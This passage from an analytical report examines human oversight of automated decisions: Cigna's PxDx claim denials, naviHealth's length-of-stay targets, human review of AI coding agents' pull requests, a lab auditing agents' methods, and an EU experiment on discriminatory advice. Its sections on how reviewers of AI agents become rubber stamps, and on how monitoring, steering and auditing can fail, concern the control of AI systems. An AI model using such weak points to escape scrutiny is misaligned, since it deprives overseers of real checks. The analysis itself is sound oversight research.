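Cigna's best argument is its comparison of PxDx to a coding check. If a clinic has typed the wrong code, a doctor's judgment adds little, and the clinic can fix the problem by resubmitting the claim. That judgment matters when the code is accurate but the list omits a good reason for the test. PxDx treats both cases the same, and someone has to look at the patient's circumstances to tell them apart. Two former Cigna doctors also complained that the claims they received lacked basic information such as the patient's race and gender.

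### Who saves and who bears an error

Cigna says that savings on medical costs go to its clients, mainly employers, and that its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims. Employers that fund their own plans do pay the medical bills, but ProPublica notes that Cigna has not provided evidence of how much it saved or passed on. As administrator of these plans, Cigna also saves its own doctors' time, regardless of who keeps the money from a refused claim.

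When an insurer wrongly refuses to pay, the patient or the clinic that treated her bears the cost, and neither has much reason to fight over a few hundred dollars. Cigna estimated in an internal document that only 5 per cent of people would appeal a PxDx denial. Appeals are even rarer in some other parts of the market. According to federal data reported by PBS News Hour, insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021, and customers appealed about 0.2 per cent of them.

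A committee of the US House of Representatives asked Cigna for documents in 2023. Its chair noted that people in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans (private plans that replace ordinary Medicare) appealed about one in five refusals of advance approval for treatment, and that about 80 per cent of those appealed were overturned. At least 16 per cent of all the refusals were therefore reversed. The 80 per cent rate may not apply to PxDx, because people who appeal probably have stronger cases and advance approval differs from the review of a bill.

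If 16 per cent of Cigna's 300,000 PxDx denials were wrong, that would be 48,000 errors. If patients appealed 5 per cent of all denials, there would be 15,000 appeals. Even if every appeal challenged a wrongful denial and succeeded, 33,000 errors would remain. At an appeal rate of 0.2 per cent, appeals could correct at most 600 errors.

Because appeals are rare, the doctors also get little feedback. In the earlier model of the overseer's choice, d is the chance that someone traces a wrong acceptance back to the overseer, and here it could hardly exceed the appeal rate. With d at 0.05 and the other invented values unchanged (c = 0.5, R = 2, A = 10), the threshold for overriding is exactly 1. A doctor who considered only her own interests would therefore never gain by rejecting the software's recommendation, however poor it looked.

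### How nH Predict estimated a stay

naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, manages care for several insurers' Medicare Advantage plans. Much of this is rehabilitation in nursing homes after a fall, an operation or a serious illness. Its software, nH Predict, compares a new patient with a database of about six million earlier ones. A case manager enters details such as the patient's age, living situation and physical abilities, and the software estimates how many days of care she will need. Amber Lynch, a former case manager, told STAT that it left out many relevant conditions and anything that happened during the stay, such as pneumonia.

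The estimate also depends on how long earlier patients were able to stay. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies algorithmic bias, told STAT that "length of stay is not some biological variable", according to the AI Incident Database. Some patients leave early because they cannot pay or have poor insurance. A prediction can therefore be accurate about when patients leave and still be a bad guide to what a patient needs.

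Ross and Herman, the STAT reporters, reconstructed one case from records. The software predicted that a patient named Walter would need 16.6 days of care. A naviHealth medical director cited this estimate when he or she claimed that Walter had recovered too much to meet Medicare's coverage criteria. Her insurer refused further payment two days later. A doctor therefore took part in the decision and used the prediction as evidence about the patient's condition.

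In 2021, employees complained that more senior managers were rejecting their attempts to bypass the algorithm and pay for longer stays, according to internal communications that STAT (2023) obtained. Several of the patients still needed daily infusions to treat infections. According to Ars Technica's summary of STAT's findings, the company told case managers in 2022 to keep stays within 3 per cent of the predicted number of days, then narrowed the target to 1 per cent in 2023. Case managers who missed it faced discipline or dismissal. Lynch said naviHealth fired her for missing the target and for falling behind on paperwork.

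For a predicted stay of 16.6 days, a 3 per cent margin is about twelve hours and a 1 per cent margin is about four. No experienced clinician would expect to forecast a recovery that closely. However, STAT describes the 1 per cent figure as an overall target, so it may have applied to the average of many stays, which would leave more room in any single case. If a case manager had twenty patients with this prediction, their predicted stays would total 332 days. A 3 per cent margin would let her add about ten days across the group, enough to give one patient an extra week. A 1 per cent margin would let her add just over three days, so to give one patient an extra week she would have to send others home earlier than predicted, whether or not they were ready.

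A target of this kind also makes the evidence of the software's accuracy unreliable. If case managers end coverage close to the predicted day, actual stays will match the predictions, and the tool will look accurate. If any of these shortened stays later entered the database, they would influence the predictions for new patients.

### UnitedHealth's reply

UnitedHealth and naviHealth repeatedly told STAT that the algorithm was only a guide. A naviHealth spokesperson told KFF Health News that the company did not use the algorithm to make coverage decisions. The spokesperson said its purpose was to help patients and facilities plan for discharge, and that predicted lengths of stay "are estimates only". UnitedHealth told Healthcare Dive that it bases coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan.

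This may accurately describe the company's formal policy. A medical director may have made the final decision in every case, and the criteria in the file may have been Medicare's. But a case manager who may lose her job for departing from an estimate will not treat it as only a guide. The reply would be more convincing if UnitedHealth had explained the purpose of the 1 per cent target. KFF Health News also contrasts the spokesperson's account with naviHealth's website, where the company boasted of saving insurers money by restricting care.

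### Too little time, or a penalty for disagreeing

Cigna and naviHealth weakened oversight in different ways. A Cigna doctor with 1.2 seconds to review a denial could not find out whether it was wrong, and so lacked what Sterz et al. call epistemic access. A naviHealth case manager might know that a patient was too ill to leave but still have good reason to keep quiet.

The earlier model can show why extra time solves only the first problem. Time pressure raises c, the effort of overriding. A conformity target adds a separate penalty, T, which the overseer pays for every override, including a correct one. The threshold becomes:

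p > (c + T + R) / (dA + R)

With d back at 0.1 and no conformity penalty, the threshold is 0.83, as before. If the employer gives the overseer so much time that c falls to zero, the threshold drops to 0.67. If c stays at zero but there is a conformity penalty of 1, the threshold rises to 3 / 3, or 1, and she has no personal reason to override even when she is certain. Hiring more staff would not change this, since the employer would still penalise people for acting on the better judgments it had paid for.

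Time pressure and penalties for departing from the software can overlap. Lynch, for example, had both a daily caseload to document and a target for length of stay. But they need different remedies. An insurer can give its doctors more time by lowering caseloads, but to remove the penalty it has to stop grading staff by how closely they follow the software.

### What the courts have decided so far

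Patients who sued Cigna in California in July 2023 allege, among other things, that the company promised decisions by a medical director but left them to PxDx. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case proceed in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Cigna had argued that it kept its promise because doctors operated the system. The judge rejected this reading because it would let an algorithm make the decision while a doctor only pushed a button, which contradicted the plan's wording. He added that, on the facts alleged, doctors who spent 1.2 seconds per request could not even provide oversight.

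At this stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and, as Courthouse News explains, does not decide the merits. The order therefore settles little about what happened inside Cigna. The judge also dismissed every plaintiff's claim for unpaid benefits, because none had identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. He ruled for Cigna on one factual point, that PxDx had not processed the claims of three plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named. Cigna had submitted evidence of this, and the three plaintiffs had offered nothing to rebut it.

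In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and denied the allegations about speed, but admitted using PxDx to determine whether certain services are medically necessary. California law reserves that decision for a licensed professional, regardless of what the company calls its software.

The parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) records that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by August 2026 and that a trial was scheduled for 30 November 2027. A similar suit is under way in Connecticut. Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that the plaintiffs asked the court on 30 October 2026 to let them represent three million Cigna members. They had argued in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) that the case suits a group action because Cigna applied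 one process to everybody, with no individual determination by a physician. If Cigna can show that its doctors did consider patients individually, it will weaken both the accusation and the case for a group action.

The suit against UnitedHealth began in Minnesota in November 2023 and relies partly on STAT's reporting. The plaintiffs allege that the company used nH Predict to cut off care and that most denials were overturned when patients appealed. UnitedHealth says the suit has no merit. In February 2025 the court dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaced them, but it let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith continue. It did not decide whether the software determined the denials.

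In October 2024 the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Refusal of Recovery*, a staff report on UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. It found that UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9 per cent of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020 and 22.7 per cent in 2022, while the company was automating more of its reviews. The increase is consistent with pressure to cut costs, but the figures cannot isolate the effect of nH Predict. They cover permission to begin care, whereas the length-of-stay targets concern when it ends.

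### Does a duty that a clinician decide change anything?

Before the scandal, California already allowed only a competent licensed professional to refuse care on grounds of medical necessity, and the plaintiffs in the Cigna case rely on that provision. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies the principle to artificial intelligence, algorithms and "other software tools", so an insurer gains little by calling its system mere software. The professional must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances.

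Arizona's HB 2175 took effect in July 2026. According to Knight, in *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, it requires a medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually, exercise independent judgment and not rely solely on someone else's recommendation. Knight's article comes from CureIS Healthcare, which has an interest in how insurers manage such decisions. She also cites a June 2026 piece in *The Lancet*, which observed that a human in the loop often gives symbolic reassurance rather than real protection.

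Federal rules for Medicare Advantage, in force since January 2024, require insurers to assess the individual patient and to have a suitably qualified professional review a refusal on medical grounds. Guidance from the federal Medicare agency in February 2024 allows insurers to use software to help predict a length of stay, but not to end care based on the prediction alone. This restriction addresses the reasoning in Walter's case more directly than a general duty to involve a doctor. An insurer can still set staff a target based on the prediction and have them record other reasons for each decision.

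None of these rules sets a minimum time per case or a maximum caseload. An insurer that wanted to do the minimum could replace the batch signature with a separate click for each claim. At ten seconds each, 300,000 reviews would need fewer than three full-time doctors, and every file would show an individual decision. SB 1120 requires reviewers to consider the patient's clinical history, which no one can do in ten seconds. But a regulator who sees only the sign-off cannot tell whether the doctor considered it.

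The duty does give patients and regulators a legal basis for asking how the doctor reached her decision. The Maryland Insurance Administration told ProPublica that medical directors would find it difficult to meet the state's requirements if they were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output. A rule requiring a real review makes a time of 1.2 seconds evidence of a violation, provided that someone outside the company can obtain the figure. Cigna had it because it was timing its doctors for its own purposes. The House committee asked for related records, including the number of denials by each medical director and how often appeals overturned them. Regulators who routinely collected such data could identify doctors with impossible workloads without waiting for a patient to appeal.

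## A software company's target to double output: reviewing the work of AI agents

Programmers' tools log who reviewed each change to the code, when, and with what comments, so software companies routinely keep the kind of record that an insurance regulator would have to demand. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, used such logs to study a company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their productivity with AI within twelve months. Output per developer doubled, but so did the load on each reviewer, and the share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent.

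An AI agent is a system that takes a goal, plans the steps and carries them out using other software. Suppose a developer asks one to add a feature that lets customers download their invoices. The language model inside the agent reads the relevant files and drafts a plan. The agent then edits the code, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. The edits go into a pull request, a proposed set of changes that colleagues can read line by line. A colleague may ask for corrections or approve it, with or without a comment. Merging the pull request adds the changes to the shared code, and at this company they then went live automatically. If they cause trouble, a developer can revert them, which means undoing them with a further change.

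The reviewer oversees the agent and can override it by asking for corrections or refusing to approve its work. The company measured progress in merged pull requests per engineer per month, so an hour spent reviewing a colleague's code added nothing to the reviewer's own count.

### What happened to output and review

The logs covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers did not reach the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces.

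To estimate how much of the increase came from AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after first using an AI coding tool. They used 113 colleagues who never adopted one to estimate how output would have changed without the tools. Developers started in different months, which helped to separate the tools' effect from company-wide changes. The preferred estimate is a gain of about 1.5 times per developer. However, one alternative method found a smaller effect that was not statistically significant, and developers chose when to start and how heavily to use the tools.

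He and colleagues call their results an "upper envelope" because conditions were unusually favourable. The company was young, keen on AI and willing to pay for the tools without a cap. Even there, adoption raised output by 44 per cent in newer parts of the code and by a statistically insignificant 12 per cent in parts from before 2022. Output at other companies will probably rise by less, but their reviewers may not have an easier time, because older code may be harder to check.

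Total volume grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing grew 1.5 times. The table applies the study's approximate shares to every 100 pull requests the company handled before the target.

| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Reviewed by a person without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

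The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers' capacity for detailed review seems to have been fixed, and the extra work went into approvals without comment. A reviewer may still have read the code carefully and found nothing wrong before approving it this way. Over the same period, the share of pull requests reviewed by AI tools rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

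Waiting times rose, and the company then shortened them by sending a smaller share of changes through detailed review. At the peak in 2025, the slowest tenth of pull requests took at least about 66 hours from first commit (the first saved piece of work) to merging, and this figure fell in early 2026. For pull requests on which a person had commented, it peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the increase in volume.

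The same thing happened elsewhere. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) cites studies of public code collections in which many pull requests written by agents received no human review. It also cites programmers' complaints that writing a change now takes much less effort than checking one.

### Two explanations for a flat revert rate

He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat and the revert rate as flat or slightly falling. Quality may have held up, leaving reviewers no more faults to find than before. Or reviewers may have begun to miss faults they would previously have caught, and nobody noticed them soon enough to revert the changes. The invented figures below show how either explanation could produce the same revert rate.

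| | Faulty when submitted | Share of faults that review stops | Share of the rest that someone reverts | Revert rate | Faulty changes left in the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the target | 10% | 60% | 50% | 2% | 2% |
| Better code, weaker review | 5% | 20% | 50% | 2% | 2% |
| Same code, weaker review | 10% | 20% | 25% | 2% | 6% |

Automated review could also have stopped the faults that people no longer caught, in which case the top row would still describe the company. Even without a review, the developer who instructed the agent may have checked the work herself. In the survey behind *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 89.8 per cent of respondents said they always or often verified AI-generated code.

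The strongest evidence that quality held up comes from a check on later repairs. He and colleagues measured how often developers followed their own merged pull requests with a bug fix in the same part of the company's code within one or two weeks. Bug fixes followed AI-written changes more often than other changes, but so did new features, by nearly the same margin. Developers who submitted AI-written changes were therefore busier overall, without a disproportionate increase in repairs. The check misses faults that surface after a month or that a colleague fixes. It also compares AI-written changes with others from the same period, so it would not detect a decline in review that affected both.

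Other figures are harder to interpret. The researchers estimate that, at the level of AI use reached by April 2026, each developer's bug fixes had grown by a factor of 2.6, all pull requests by 1.8 and reverts by only 1.4. Developers may have been clearing a backlog of old bugs, or repairing new faults with a further change instead of undoing the original one. The researchers also used titles to classify the work, and AI tools may title the same work differently. He and colleagues read the flat rates only as evidence against an acute collapse in quality.

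Three further kinds of data would help to settle the question:

- The company could plant known errors in pull requests and count how many reviewers catch. A falling catch rate would show that review had weakened, whatever happened to the revert rate.
- Experienced engineers could re-examine a random selection of silently approved changes, from before and after the target, without knowing which were which. If the later ones contained more serious faults, quality had fallen.
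- Incident records could link each failure to the change that caused it, over a year instead of two weeks.

Logs of reviewing time would be easier to collect. Reviewers who spend no longer on large changes than on small ones are probably not reading the large ones closely. But managers could also use the logs to rank staff, and reviewers who knew this could leave a page open to look thorough.

### A laboratory that checks how agents work

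A reviewer who sees only an agent's result cannot find faults in how the agent reached it. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh describe fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. The team there tests whether agents such as Claude Code and Codex can do ordinary research tasks in a way scientists would accept. Passi and Singh distinguish between steering an agent before it starts work, monitoring it during the work and auditing the work afterwards.

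One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group. Its answer fell within the range the team had set as correct. The team discovered only by auditing its steps that it had used a single fly to represent all of them. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed.

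Audits of this kind happen after any damage is done and take a lot of reading. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The log ran to 7,230 words, about half an hour's reading at 240 words a minute. Asking the agent to summarise its reasoning is quicker, but the summary can be incomplete or wrong.

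Monitoring can stop an early mistake from spreading, but the person has to keep up with the software. Ryo, the lead researcher, showed how a single plot can help. The task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground, and he plotted the positions of its left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates them, so if the two lines did not rise and fall in turn, something had gone wrong. Yet the plot can look right when the labels are wrong. The programming languages Python and MATLAB start counting from zero and one respectively, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The team did not watch agents continuously, so the example shows what a person could look for during a run, but not whether she could keep looking all day.

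Steering means limiting what an agent may do and giving it guidance on the task. The team debated how much guidance to give. In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with a sparse prompt, but a detailed prompt cost more to run. Writing out every step also removes much of the benefit of delegating the task, and it guards only against errors that somebody has foreseen.

These scientists had the expertise to recognise a bad method, and their project's purpose was to find failures. A developer with a queue of pull requests and her own target to meet is in a much weaker position. Passi and Singh therefore advise deployers to provide dedicated time, training and staff for oversight, and to decide in advance who may halt an agent, demand a rerun or contest a result.

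### Who controls the conditions

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the burden of oversight falls almost entirely on users, while developers and deployers control the conditions it depends on. An agent can act in too many different ways for anyone to test them all beforehand, so someone has to supervise it while it works. This is usually the user, who also wants the agent to finish her task. The agent's developer (the provider) decides how much of its work she can see and how often it asks for permission. Her employer, like a benefits caseworker's, controls her time, training and targets. She is nevertheless told, in guidelines and on-screen messages, to double-check everything. After approving many requests, she may stop paying attention to them, a problem known as approval fatigue.

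The software company fits this argument fairly well. Its management set the target and chose the measure, and reviewers could not give themselves more time to read code. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that deployers remove output targets that discourage scrutiny, give oversight to people who do not benefit from approval, and rotate staff between tasks. But their position paper draws largely on research into other kinds of automation and does not test these measures on agents. Passi co-wrote both this paper and the laboratory study, so the two are not independent.

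Mitchell and colleagues accept that better explanations and logs would help, but argue that they would not solve the problem, because no interface can by itself prevent fatigue from long sessions or make up for a lack of competence. They answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines by arguing that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while it works.

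### Reliance and the loss of skill

Mitchell and colleagues also claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that people who supervise automation lose the practice they need for when it fails. If this happens to code reviewers, lighter workloads alone will not restore the quality of their reviews.

Most of the experimental evidence concerns learning. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes a randomised trial by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 mostly junior engineers worked with an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI assistance scored 17 percentage points lower on a quiz immediately afterwards. They finished about two minutes sooner, but this difference was not statistically significant. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception*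 (2026) cites an experiment by Sankaranarayanan in which participants later had to maintain software without AI. The failure rate was 77 per cent among those who had used AI freely and 39 per cent among those whose use had been more structured.

In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), later performance depended more on how much reasoning people still did themselves than on how often they asked AI for help. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site and found that signs of AI use were associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those who had been on teams for elite international contests.

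These results are a good reason to worry about junior developers who will later become reviewers, but they do not show that experienced reviewers lose skills they already have. In the *Technical Debt Risks* survey, 64.2 per cent of respondents named skill degradation as a problem, though the survey did not measure anyone's ability. Spatola (2026) gives more direct evidence in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reporting from his own research that people who had come to rely on a system became worse at spotting even its obvious errors. At the software company, lack of time alone could explain the thinner reviews. Asking reviewers to check work with planted errors, with no time limit, would help to distinguish lack of time from loss of skill.

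### Dropping routine approvals

One response is that people should stop approving routine steps and save their attention for consequential ones. Suppose a reviewer has two hours for 40 requests, four of which could do serious harm. She can spend three minutes on each request, or review only those four and spend half an hour on each. Mitchell and colleagues suggest a similar approach, with limits within which an agent may act without permission, automatic checks where no judgment is needed, and review of finished work as a whole instead of step by step.

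Requiring approval only for high-stakes actions works best when the stakes are visible in advance. A company can require approval before an agent deletes customer records or makes a payment, and let it correct spelling without asking. Such a rule is harder to set for errors of method. For example, averaging the speeds of some flies was the step that went wrong, but it looks routine, so it would not have been reviewed under a system that exempted routine steps.

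The employer also has to let reviewers keep the time they save. At the software company, automated review came to cover most pull requests, but the median reviewer still commented on only about three a month. As long as the target counts merged changes, time saved on routine approvals can easily go into producing more of them. Reviewing work in batches carries a similar risk, since Cigna's doctors also received their denials in batches. An employer that drops routine approvals would have to lower the output target or reserve hours for the remaining reviews. It would also need people to keep reading some of the routine work, to check whether it is routine and to stay in practice.

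## The European Commission's experiment: fairness against the employer's interest

In the summer of 2023, researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) asked 1,411 hiring and banking professionals to choose between applicants. Some received recommendations from a system that favoured men and Germans, and others from a fair system. Unlike the overseers in Poland or at naviHealth, they could reject any recommendation without giving a reason, and they had no manager to answer to. They often rejected recommendations, but no more often when the system was discriminatory than when it was fair. In interviews afterwards, participants generally put their company's interests before their own view of fairness.

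### Choosing whom to hire and whom to lend to

For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) first recruited 528 members of the public in Germany and Italy as applicants, so that the decisions would affect real people. Each applicant did two tasks. In the first, she had five minutes to add up as many sets of four small numbers as she could, and the average was 61. The second was a trust game. If a banker lent her 100 points, they would grow to 300, and she decided how many to return. She could keep them all, but applicants returned 108 on average.

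The team used the results to train systems that predicted whether an applicant would be among the best performers, based on her profile. The "generic" version used age, education, income, gender, nationality and an "interview score", which came from a short questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. This version strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The "fair" version left out gender and nationality.

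The professionals came in roughly equal numbers from human resources and banking, and from Germany and Italy. 460 decided without a system, 474 had the fair system and 477 had the generic one. They first said which characteristics mattered to them and what type of applicant they preferred, then made twelve choices, each between two applicants. Those with a system also saw its grade for each characteristic and an overall grade, on a five-step scale from double minus to double plus. The researchers told users of the generic system that it took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

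Recruiters earned 4 points for each sum that an applicant they hired got right, minus a wage of 100 points. Bankers earned whatever their borrower sent back. At €4.30 per 100 points, recruiters made about €6 on average and bankers €4.40. Applicants received money from these tasks only if somebody chose them. The choices therefore affected what people earned, but the stakes were far lower than in a real appointment or loan.

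### Effects on women and Italians

Without a system, the professionals slightly favoured women. The report's regression implies that the professionals chose the woman about 54 per cent of the time when she and a man were otherwise alike. This preference appeared in hiring but not in banking. German professionals chose an Italian over an otherwise similar German about 44 per cent of the time, while Italian professionals chose the Italian about 51 per cent of the time.

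Both systems shifted choices towards men. With the fair system, the preference for women disappeared. With the generic one, the preference shrank according to the results chapter of the JRC's report, but the report's summary says that a bias against women replaced it. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), a conference paper on the same experiment, also reports a bias against women. The discrepancy may arise because the preference reversed among male professionals but changed less among female professionals.

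The generic system also made professionals less likely to choose Italians. The fair system did not, but it left the German professionals' preference for Germans unchanged. The report shows these shifts in charts without exact figures, so their direction is clearer than their size.

The researchers also tested the economist T. A. Khan's concern that accurate, unbiased advice could make a prejudiced person discriminate more effectively. Suppose a woman would produce work worth 7 and a man work worth 6, and an employer hires the man unless the woman is better by at least 2. With perfect advice, the employer sees that the gap is only 1 and hires the man. Without it, the employer might misjudge their work as worth 8 and 5 and hire the woman. In the experiment, however, professionals' stated preferences influenced their choices about as much with either system as without one.

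### Followed equally and mostly ignored

The Commission has summarised the main result in two ways that seem to conflict. The EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024), an early article from the JRC unit behind the study, reports that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". The Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) emphasises that they were just as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one.

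Even when a system gave one applicant an overall grade two steps higher than the other, the largest gap in the experiment, professionals chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. The rate was about the same for both systems, although the researchers had predicted that people would follow the fair one more often.

Advice that people mostly ignore can still change who gets chosen. The professionals' own preference for women was only about four percentage points above an even split, so advice that moved them slightly towards men was enough to cancel it.

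Overseers who ignore advice at random also weaken a system's bias, even if nobody has noticed it. Suppose a system compares 100 pairs of equally good applicants, each a man and a woman, and recommends the man in 70. Overseers with no preference of their own follow it 55 per cent of the time. They choose the man in 38.5 of the 70 pairs where the system recommends him and in 13.5 of the other 30, which makes 52 men and 48 women. This removes most of the bias, but also most of any skill the system had. If the system had picked the better applicant in 70 out of 100 pairs, the same overseers would have picked the better one in only 52.

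The professionals' results fit this pattern. The table compares the average performance of the applicants they chose with that of the applicants the systems recommended.

| | Hiring: correct sums | Lending: points repaid |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen without a system | 59.1 | 109.1 |
| Chosen with the fair system | 59.9 | 107.2 |
| Recommended by the fair system | 61.2 | 114.9 |
| Chosen with the generic system | 59.9 | 109.8 |
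| Recommended by the generic system | 64.8 | 119.8 |

Professionals who decided alone did no better than if they had picked applicants at random, and having a system hardly helped them. The table may overstate how well the systems performed, because the researchers did not test them on a separate set of applicants. Even so, most participants would have earned more by following every recommendation.

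The overseers rejected 45 per cent of the strongest recommendations, a very high override rate compared with the 0.58 per cent in Poland. That rate alone does not show that they were vigilant. They did not reject discriminatory recommendations more often than sound ones, as they would have had to do to remove discrimination.

Overriding a recommendation in this experiment took no effort and risked at most a few euros. Nobody faced any consequence for accepting a discriminatory recommendation either. Removing the penalties for overrides, as the Polish and naviHealth cases suggest employers should, may therefore lead to more overrides without making overseers better at choosing which recommendations to override.

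The participants who used the generic system also did not seem to regard it as unfair. Although the researchers had told them how it worked, they rated it just as fair as the other group rated the fair system. Participants' reported reliance on a system did not predict how often they followed it. Employers may therefore learn little by asking overseers whether they trust the software too much.

### What participants said about their employers

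The JRC then interviewed 13 volunteers from the experiment for an hour each. Seven of them, all Italian, later joined group workshops. They repeated some of the choices while thinking aloud and talked about how such decisions worked in their own companies.

Most participants did not know whether their employer had any organised way to prevent discrimination, especially by AI systems. Others said that instructions from their superiors dealt mainly with how well candidates would perform. In the main survey, 71 per cent of the professionals said their company had a diversity policy, so such a policy may exist without reaching the people who use the software.

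When asked about the discriminatory recommendations, a German banker wanted to know whose perspective he should take, and said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people". Another banker said that it depended on company policy. An Italian recruiter, however, described non-discrimination as now an obligation in recruitment. Employers' instructions can therefore strengthen fairness as well as weaken it.

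The experiment's figures show how fairness and profit can conflict. Applicants recommended by the generic hiring system solved 3.6 more sums on average than those recommended by the fair one, which was worth about 62 cents to the recruiter. In lending, the difference was 4.9 points, or 21 cents. A similar advantage across thousands of loans might matter to a large bank. A loan officer who must both find the safest borrowers and prevent discrimination then has conflicting duties, like the personnel manager in Sterz and colleagues' example. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination, but the loan officer's appraisal may depend on how many of her loans are repaid.

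Participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override. For this loan officer, useful guidance would have to specify which duty comes first, for example that she must disregard any grade based on gender even if this lowers the expected return. Advice to "use your judgement" would leave her to settle the conflict herself and take the blame if her manager disagreed. One German banker said staff could depart from a calculated risk if they had a good justification, such as a conversation with the customer. This lets staff use information the system lacks, but does not cover cases where the calculation itself is discriminatory.

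They also wanted to know whether their decisions had turned out well. Bankers in the workshop suggested checking past recommendations against what later happened. But a loan takes years to repay, and the bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. If its officers wrongly refuse women, the bank may not be able to tell from the repayment records of the people who got loans.

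### Instructions, norms or personal bias

An overseer might let a discriminatory recommendation stand for at least three reasons. Her employer may have told her to put returns first, she may have picked up an unspoken expectation that nobody questions the scoring, or she may share the system's preferences. Knowledge4Policy's *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes*, the Commission's page about the project, lists the related aim of finding out whether people use AI to discriminate deliberately or through misplaced confidence. Restrictions might be needed if the discrimination is deliberate, but well-meaning users might need only help.

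Because the researchers decided who saw which system, they could separate the effect of the advice from that of the professionals' own preferences, and both influenced their choices. Professionals tended to choose the types of applicant they had said they preferred, although in the group without a system, a stated gender preference had no clear effect. Professionals in that group also favoured applicants of their own nationality more than their stated preferences predicted. Gaudeul and colleagues interpret this as unconscious bias, but some professionals may have known about their preference and not wanted to admit it.

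The experiment provides little evidence about the effect of instructions or norms, because it had no employer. None of the three groups was told to maximise returns or saw what colleagues did. The report concludes that overseers go along with discrimination when it serves their organisation's norms and objectives, citing as support the equal rates at which participants followed the advice. But those rates would also be equal if participants had paid little attention to the advice. The results also do not suggest that participants gave up fairness for money, since most passed up the extra earnings the systems offered.

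The conclusion about organisations therefore depends on the interviews, which are suggestive but limited. The thirteen participants were volunteers, who may be unusually interested in AI or willing to talk about discrimination. They said what they would do under a company policy, but nobody observed them doing it. Several did not distinguish formal policy from general company strategy, so their answers do not separate the effect of a written instruction from that of an unwritten norm. The report also cites research by Ghasemaghaei and Kordzadeh, who found that people do not necessarily feel guilty about following a biased algorithm. One interpretation is that responsibility seems to pass to the authority giving the direction, which could happen with either an instruction or a norm.

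A further experiment could separate the explanations by adding an invented employer who keeps the profits. One group would receive a written instruction to maximise returns, another would see that earlier colleagues had mostly accepted the system's advice, and a third would get neither. If the instruction increased discrimination even among people with no preference between men and women, personal bias could not fully explain the discrimination.

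The answer matters because each cause needs a different remedy. An employer can quickly withdraw a bad instruction, but a norm may persist even after the employer forbids it. For personal bias, the JRC proposes monitoring overrides and requiring people to explain them. This would treat the overseer as another possible source of error, an approach known as institutionalised distrust. In Poland, however, overrides were rare partly because only they had to be justified. A company could avoid making agreement the easier choice by also reviewing a sample of accepted recommendations. It could also hide applicants' gender from the people who choose between them.

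### Recruiters at a Danish job portal

Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, hides candidates' names, photographs, dates of birth and gender from its recruiters, who search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, software has first shown the recruiters a list of recommended candidates, which they may use or skip before searching for themselves. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 of these searches, made between April 2023 and July 2025. Kaya works for Jobindex.

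They measured fairness by comparing the shares of qualified women and qualified men whom a recruiter or the software selected. If 40 women and 60 men are qualified and a recruiter contacts 8 of the women and 15 of the men, the shares are 20 and 25 per cent and their ratio is 0.8. Under a common American rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is unacceptable, though Kaya and Bogers use the rule only as an illustration.

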